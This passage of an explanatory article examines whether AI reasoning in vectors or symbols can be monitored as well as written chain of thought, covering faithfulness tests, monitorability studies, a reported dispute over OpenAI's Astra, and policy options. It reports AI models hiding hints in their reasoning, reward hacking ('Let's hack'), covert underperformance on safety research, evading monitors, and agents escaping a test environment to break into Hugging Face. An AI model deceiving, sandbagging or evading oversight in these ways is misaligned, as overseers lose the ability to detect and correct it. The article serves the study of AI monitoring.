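On images, the method was slightly more accurate than the original model and faster. It took 0.81 seconds per question on a test of visual mathematics, compared with 1.64 for the original and 7.05 for the version that wrote out its reasoning. On arithmetic, it was far less accurate than written reasoning. Zhao and colleagues attribute that gap to length, because written reasoning scored only 10.3% when they cut it off after six tokens. But a model trained to write full solutions is bound to do badly when cut off early, so this comparison makes the vectors look better than they are.

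Learning to explain did not make the vectors less useful, and on images it turned a small loss of accuracy into a small gain. Suleymanzade and colleagues found something similar with MUX. Its accuracy was 32.7% when training matched none of the six vectors to a written step, and 48.2% when it matched all six. At least for small models that learn from written solutions, readable vectors seem easier to learn than unrestricted ones. But the vectors could drift away from the explanations if developers later rewarded the model only for correct answers.

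The explanations may not be true. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o rate, from 1 to 5, how closely the explanations matched reference texts written for the same questions. The best version scored 4.3 for restating the question, but no version scored above about 3.4 for the reasoning itself. To test faithfulness, they also had GPT-4o rate, from 0 to 1, how well each explanation agreed with the model's final answer. The best version averaged 0.53 when the answer was right and 0.24 when it was wrong.

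Agreement between an explanation and an answer is weak evidence that the explanation is faithful. An invented justification that led to the right answer would get a high rating. A model could also give both a good explanation and a good answer to an easy question without either depending on the other. In an example from the paper, Tom sails from 1 to 4 pm at 10 miles per hour and returns at 6 miles per hour. The explanation correctly works out three hours, 30 miles and a return trip of five hours. The model still answers "2", so the reasoning in the explanation did not produce its answer.

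Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee transparency, and that the usual tests of faithfulness, which alter a model's written reasoning, have no direct counterpart for vectors. Researchers could come close by replacing one of the ship's vectors with one that encodes a four-hour trip. If the explanation is faithful, it should change to 40 miles, and the model's answer should change too. If only the explanation changes, the model is translating vectors that it doesn't use to reach its answer.

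### Are pictures easier to check?

A person can look at a generated picture without a translator, but may still misread its role in the decision. If the delivery robot draws the yard with the dog off its chain, a closed gate, a wet path and a bin in front of the side door, and then goes to the front door, its owner will probably assume that it was avoiding the dog. The gate, the path or the bin could also have been the reason. The picture may also have had no influence on the robot's choice. In the MentisOculi tests, the moves a model drew often differed from those in its written answer.

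One clear advantage of pictures is that people know what an edit to them means. Anyone can see that a redrawn picture shows the dog on its chain, but nobody can be sure that a change to a vector turns "loose" into "chained" and does nothing else. The owner could redraw the picture with the dog chained, the gate open or the bin moved, one change at a time, and see which change sends the robot to the side door. Yan and colleagues' wrong edits lowered o3's accuracy, so at least some models depend on what a picture shows. Finding which features matter can take many trials, because features may matter only in combination, and ten features that can each be present or absent give 1,024 possible pictures.

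A network might also respond to patterns of pixels too faint for a person to notice. People could check for this by having another program redraw the picture with the same visible content and seeing whether the robot behaves the same way.

Vectors that stand for images are harder to inspect. Someone could train a decoder to draw them, but it would have to make up whatever the vectors leave out, such as the dog's fur in a realistic drawing. The viewer couldn't tell which details came from the robot's prediction and which from the decoder. The drawing may also look convincing even when the model doesn't use the vectors, and Mirage made little use of its own.

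### A standard for trusting a reading

A trustworthy reading of a model's thoughts should help people predict what the model will do in new cases better than they could from the question alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model that could see the full input would probably score highly on most of their tests. If the robot has already been told that the dog is loose, a description that mentions a loose dog adds nothing, so a description that helps people predict an unexpected turn towards the front door is more useful.

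A reading should also correctly predict what happens when researchers edit the thought, as in the test that changes Carmen's 30 to 50. Researchers should choose the edit based on the meaning they have read, and write down the result they expect before they look. By this standard, the half-successful edit to the rabbit couplet is a better result than a larger effect from an edit tuned to produce the right answer.

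Finally, a program that reads a model's vectors should flag what it can't read. Anthropic's verbaliser produces fluent paragraphs even when many of the details are false. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's program does better because it returns no solution when its checks fail, and those failures often coincide with wrong answers. Developers could test any such program by mixing in random vectors and vectors from unrelated problems, then counting how often it returns no description for them. They could also publish how much performance the model loses when the descriptions replace the vectors.

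None of these methods yet meets the whole standard. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's program makes checkable predictions and can decline to answer, but they didn't edit the vectors themselves. Anthropic's method has passed some intervention tests, but it doesn't mark which of its claims are unreliable. Self-explainable reasoning produces the most convenient explanations of the three, but there is the least evidence that its explanations describe what produced the answer.

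## The dispute over giving up readable reasoning

No tool can yet read a model's vectors reliably enough to replace reading its text. Developers who move reasoning out of ordinary language would therefore lose a partial view of what a model is doing, with nothing to replace it. Some safety researchers think that no gain in speed or ability justifies this. Others reply that the view is already poor and that keeping it limits speed and ability.

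### The case for keeping words

In July 2025, 41 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) that readable reasoning gives developers a rare opportunity to improve safety. They recommended having an automated monitor read a model's chain of thought and flag signs that it intends to misbehave. Reasoning models learn mainly from rewards for good final answers, so training gives them little direct incentive to make their reasoning look innocent. Models have written "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning before doing so.

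Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a bad plan might appear in the text. The first is that models often write out reasoning even when they could do it without writing. The second, stronger reason is that some reasoning has to be written out. In a standard transformer, a result from the last layer can return to the first only through the text, so a long enough series of steps that each depend on the last has to pass through it.

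Suppose the delivery robot's model can do five dependent steps in one pass (an invented figure). Throwing a parcel over the fence and recording it as delivered might take three steps, and the model could do them all without writing any down. Stealing parcels for weeks and keeping the records consistent might take forty steps, or eight passes, so the model would have to write something down at least seven times.

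Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the argument has gaps. They expect people will usually understand what the model has to write, because models learn to use words from human writing, but sometimes people may not. The text might contain only the innocent part of a plan while the model works out the rest in its layers. Some serious harms may need little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with important tasks.

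They call the opportunity fragile because ordinary development decisions could end it. More reinforcement learning could make the text drift away from English. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good could teach it to improve only the appearance of its reasoning. Even rewards for the answer alone can affect the reasoning, since the same network writes both. New architectures might let a model reason at length without writing anything.

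OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested how well the idea works in practice. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest in a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a task. The researchers built 13 evaluations of three kinds. In the first, they changed the model's situation, for example by adding a hint, and checked whether a monitor could tell why the model's behaviour changed. In the second, they used problems that can be solved in only a few ways and asked the monitor which way the model had used. In the third, they asked the monitor to predict a measurable property of the result.

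In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. The main exception was a test of whether monitors could spot reasoning about flattering the user, where monitorability was very low. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor. Two large reinforcement learning runs did not clearly reduce monitorability, though two runs can't rule out harm at a larger scale.

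The researchers also found that a small model that reasons at length can be about as capable as a large model that reasons briefly, and easier to monitor. The small model takes more computation to run, and OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax".

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that models' reasoning was consistently less monitorable on harder tasks. This doesn't contradict the argument from necessity, whose conclusion is only that a model must write more on a hard task. A monitor may still fail to follow what the model writes.

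### How faithful is written reasoning?

The usual reply to Korbak and colleagues is that written reasoning is often unfaithful, meaning it doesn't match what produced the answer. In April 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave two models test questions with hints about the answers. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers and left out the hint.

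Both models are now old, and later work suggests that the test was too strict. A hint that the answer is 12 might lead a model to find a valid calculation that gives 12 and write it down. The hint would then have shaped the written steps without appearing in them. In July 2026, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that hints can influence the steps in this way. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the test for not mentioning the hint were faithful by other measures.

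Such tests also reveal little about long, difficult tasks. Korbak and colleagues point out that the tests typically use simple questions and don't separate the reasoning a model has to write out from the reasoning it tends to write out. A model that can answer a multiple-choice question in one pass doesn't need written reasoning, so whatever it writes may only be a justification for an answer it would have reached anyway.

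A monitor can also use an unfaithful chain of thought. If a model writes that it will edit the tests its code has to pass, a monitor can predict cheating even if the model never mentions the hint that gave it the idea. But reading more text can make a monitor worse. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which the earlier GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19% of these violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought.

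Exame notes that OpenAI's technical report doesn't explain the drop or give the number of records. The institute warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. One precaution would be to run two monitors, one that sees the reasoning and one that doesn't, and investigate anything either flags. In this simulation, the pair would have missed at most 19% of violations, though it would probably have raised more false alarms.

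A model's written reasoning can also lack the decision that matters most. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's finding that, in most sessions where Astra did poor work on safety research, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to do so.

### The case for an explicit trade

Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, who developed Abstract Chain-of-Thought, accept that their 64 blank symbols make reasoning harder to read. In a blog post about the work, they argue that written reasoning offers only "surface-level legibility" because it isn't reliably faithful. They say developers already trade legibility against cost, and the symbols make that trade explicit. Users could choose symbols where cost matters most, such as when a model solves the same problem many times and takes the most common answer, and words where people need to read the reasoning.

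Ramji and colleagues concede that nobody can yet monitor their symbols in terms people understand. They also say that if written reasoning were more faithful, giving it up would be harder to accept, and should be.

Their argument is strongest for tasks in which nobody would read the reasoning anyway. It is weaker as a general defence, because even an unfaithful chain of thought can expose a plan that undeciphered symbols would hide. Some reasoning that no person would read also still needs to be monitored. A company that runs millions of agents has the most to save by shortening their reasoning, but it also has the greatest need for automated monitors, because people can't check that many agents.

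Whether companies will give up readable reasoning depends partly on how well wordless reasoning works. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* collects six arguments that they will adopt wordless reasoning and seven that they won't. Several are about training. Having to compute vectors one after another is a serious disadvantage in the first stage of training, when models learn from huge amounts of text. The disadvantage is smaller in reinforcement learning, because the reward usually comes only after a complete answer. Companies are using a growing share of their computing power for reinforcement learning.

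Readable reasoning also has commercial value. Customers use it to find out why a model ignored an instruction, and developers use it to detect misuse. One commenter on the post adds that it might improve a model's abilities, because the model could reread its reasoning, insert a correction where it went wrong and train on the improved version. The post's author replies that a model might eventually learn to reflect on its vectors too, though this could be much harder.

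The post reaches no firm conclusion, but it suggests that companies probably wouldn't keep readable reasoning for long if models without it became much more capable. If so, voluntary commitments to readable reasoning would be most likely to fail when keeping them meant giving up the most capability.

A third reply is that better tools for reading vectors may replace readable text. Developers already use some of these tools. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI's monitoring system first uses probes to look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity, and other models then review its reasoning and actions. OpenAI tested the system on records from July 2026, when its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The system raised an alert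 about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. But the test replayed a known incident and used the whole system, so it doesn't show that probes could detect such behavior without readable text.

### The Astra dispute

The argument became public on 1 September 2026, when *The Information* cited an unnamed source "with knowledge of Astra's development" as saying that OpenAI had built the model with looped layers, which let it do more computation before it writes each token. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, responded that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

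Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought. He said the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Hashim points out that Pachocki didn't deny that Astra uses loops. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it to Pachocki's statement.

Greenblatt and Pachocki both helped write the 2025 paper that called readable reasoning fragile, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. The paper recommends that developers consider whether to go ahead with a new architecture that makes models harder to monitor, and explain their decision when they release the model. It doesn't oppose every new architecture.

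The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, explained why Pachocki's figure matters. Suppose a model needs 1,000 layers of computation to work out a harmful plan. If it can run 120 layers before writing, it has to write at least eight times along the way. If it can run 240, it has to write at least four times. Whether the extra layers come from loops makes no difference, and developers had been building deeper networks for years with little protest. (These layer counts are illustrations. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's.)

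Alexander also asked why a company would stop at a few loops. Each loop uses computation that could have gone to writing more tokens, so at some point adding loops is no longer worthwhile. Models also learn to reason from human writing, which contains no examples of endless silent thought. Alexander had an AI model estimate the benefits, and the result was that doubling a model's depth with loops helps about an eighth as much as adding the same number of real layers. This is only a rough guess, but it suggests why OpenAI might have used loops sparingly.

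On this analysis, Astra's reported design is closer to a deeper transformer than to a model that reasons only in vectors. But halving the number of times a model has to write still gives a monitor fewer chances to notice a plan, and some plans that used to require writing would no longer require any. Some critics also object to the precedent. They think a company should never trade any monitorability for performance, because a series of small steps is hard to stop once it starts.

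OpenAI's own tests soon showed that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models. Astra's model card reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. At most output lengths, monitors did significantly worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI also measured controllability, which is how often a model follows instructions to change how it writes its reasoning. A high score is a bad sign because it means the text depends less on what the model needs to write to solve the problem. In March 2026, OpenAI had reported that reasoning models struggled to follow such instructions. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied 1.7% of the time on reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. OpenAI's tests also found that Astra could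 sometimes evade monitoring, and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes a later finding that Astra's successor is better at evading it in some tests.

| Claim | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier models | OpenAI's published tests | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's statement | Outsiders can't check it |
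| It uses looped layers | One unnamed source | Reported; Pachocki did not deny it |
| The loops made it harder to monitor | An inference from the other claims | Not established |

OpenAI also says that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, concludes that models may be getting both safer and harder to monitor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have misbehaved less, or monitors may have missed more of what it did.

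### Why models need to write less

Loops are only one possible cause. In November 2026, OpenAI published a broader study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, by Pachocki, Korbak and 13 others. It examined two indirect signs that a model may be hard to monitor. One is how well it solves problems without writing out its reasoning, and the other is controllability.

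They found that models could do more without writing when the base model had lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> log p(w<sub>i</sub> | earlier words))

where p(w<sub>i</sub> | earlier words) is the probability the model gives to the i-th of N words. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. At one half, its perplexity is 2. Developers have always tried to lower this number, so a large part of the threat to readable reasoning comes from ordinary progress.

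Some changes to the architecture also helped models work without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues call both signs imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. However, Inc. Russia, a business news site, reports that in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors.

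The finding about reinforcement learning seems to conflict with the earlier one that two large training runs did no clear damage, but the two studies measured different things. The earlier study measured how well monitors did, and the new one measured abilities that could make monitoring fail later. The training data also matters. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports that reinforcement learning made reasoning more monitorable with some data but not with other data, and that varied data and instruction-following examples were especially important.

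draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, compiled further evidence that better base models can do more without writing. The post calls on all leading developers to publish how perplexity relates to the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that their models can complete without written reasoning. Though it appeared after OpenAI's study, it still describes Astra as only "reportedly" looped.

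These findings weaken the idea that developers can keep a model's reasoning monitorable just by refusing to use vectors. A model could keep writing perfect English while doing more and more of its important reasoning in internal computation that the text doesn't show.

### Training the text to be more informative

Developers may be able to push in the other direction. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, began by working out how much a chain of thought can help a monitor. Let X be the prompt, Z the chain of thought, O the model's output and Y the property that the monitor has to predict, such as whether the output breaks a rule. If δ is the most accuracy that an ideal monitor could gain by reading the chain as well as the prompt, then

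0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X))

where I is mutual information, as before. If the chain carries 0.02 units of information about Y, reading it can raise accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. If it carries none, reading it can't help at all.

A chain can tell a reader a lot about the output and nothing about the property that matters:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The delivery robot's reasoning might show exactly which path it will take through the yard but contain no clue about whether it will lie about the delivery. All the information is then in the last term. This limits the argument from necessity, because a chain of reasoning that the model needs to solve a problem is informative about the output but not necessarily about misbehaviour.

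Real monitors fall short of the ideal in two ways. They may misunderstand the chain, which Anwar and colleagues call the information gap, or they may understand it and still misjudge the behaviour, which they call elicitation error. Using a copy of the model as the monitor removes the information gap in theory, even if the model writes in a private code. But the copy may still misjudge the model's behaviour, which is the kind of shared blind spot the UK institute warns about.

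Anwar and colleagues then trained models to write more informative chains. For each prompt, the model writes 16 chains and outputs. The added reward for an output o with chain z is based on

log p(o | z, x) − log( (1/16) Σ<sub>k</sub> p(o | z<sub>k</sub>, x) )

where x is the prompt and z<sub>k</sub> is the k-th chain. The first term is high when the chain makes its own output likely. The second is high when the other chains make that output likely too. If a chain gives its output a probability of 0.8 and the average over all 16 is 0.2, the result is log 4, or about 1.39. If every chain gives the output the same probability, the result is zero, because reading the chain tells nobody anything new. The researchers also adjust for the output's length and cap the reward.

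They tested this on tasks with deliberately flawed scoring. In one, a model wrote code and earned the reward for passing two tests it could see, while a hidden third test checked whether the code really worked. They report that the added reward kept chains of thought informative even when they also trained the model against a monitor, and that it reduced cheating. The text remained almost fully legible.

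The reward doesn't guarantee legibility, because it depends on how well the model's chain predicts its own output. A code that only the model can decode could therefore score as highly as English. Anthropic's verbalisers sometimes drifted into such a code when researchers rewarded them only for reconstruction. Anwar and colleagues' models started out reasoning in ordinary language and apparently kept doing so, but much longer training could change that.

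A follow-up, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026), used the same kind of reward in a separate stage after other training. The method was applied to three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case because it had been compressed, and all three became easier to monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately degraded.

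The result for compressed reasoning suggests that shortening a chain doesn't permanently destroy its value to a monitor, and that developers could shorten it first and then repair some of the damage. How much money this saves depends on how short the chain stays after the repair. The method has been tested on text, and it offers no obvious way to make a vector readable, since a vector can contain a lot of information about an answer and still mean nothing to a person.

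### Four policies

The simplest policy is to keep all long reasoning in text. It needs no new tools, and developers already know how to search, store and check text. But it means accepting the monitorability tax and giving up any abilities that only vectors can provide. Korbak and colleagues don't support an unconditional rule, because directly training the reasoning might make a model much safer while making it only slightly harder to monitor. According to OpenAI's November study, keeping text also isn't enough if models depend on it less and less.

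A second policy would limit how much computation a model can do between readable outputs. *13 Arguments* suggests defining such a limit by counting the large calculations that a model has to do one after another, and treats more than 10,000 of them without readable text as neuralese. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, does about 470 in one pass, five in each of its 94 layers. Even a model twice as deep would do far fewer than 10,000, so a limit this loose would allow Astra's reported design and much deeper ones.

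A limit on calculations also doesn't account for training, since a better-trained model can solve harder problems at the same depth. Regulators could therefore set a second limit on results, such as the longest task a model can complete without writing, which is the figure draganover wants companies to publish. Developers might also reduce hidden computation. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes training a model to stop its passes early on tokens that are easy to predict, in the hope that it will write out more of its reasoning.

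A third policy would allow symbols or vectors if the developer supplies a reader that has passed independent tests. The reader would have to help monitors predict bad behaviour in new cases, as readable text does. Testers could train two versions of a model, one that reasons in words and one that reasons in shorthand, give both the same opportunities to cheat, and compare how often monitors catch each. The developer would have to repeat the test after every round of training, because the meaning of the shorthand may change. Nobody has yet published a reader that passes such a test.

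The last policy would restrict unreadable reasoning to low-stakes uses, much as Ramji and colleagues propose. A program that sorts holiday photographs could use vectors freely, while one that controls a power station would have to reason in words. But the same model often does both kinds of work, and a harmless task can become serious when somebody gives the model a password or access to a bank account. The rule would therefore work better if it depended on what the model can do at each moment rather than on the type of product. The delivery robot could plan its path across the yard in vectors, but before opening anyone's door it would have to write out its reasons and wait for a monitor to read them.
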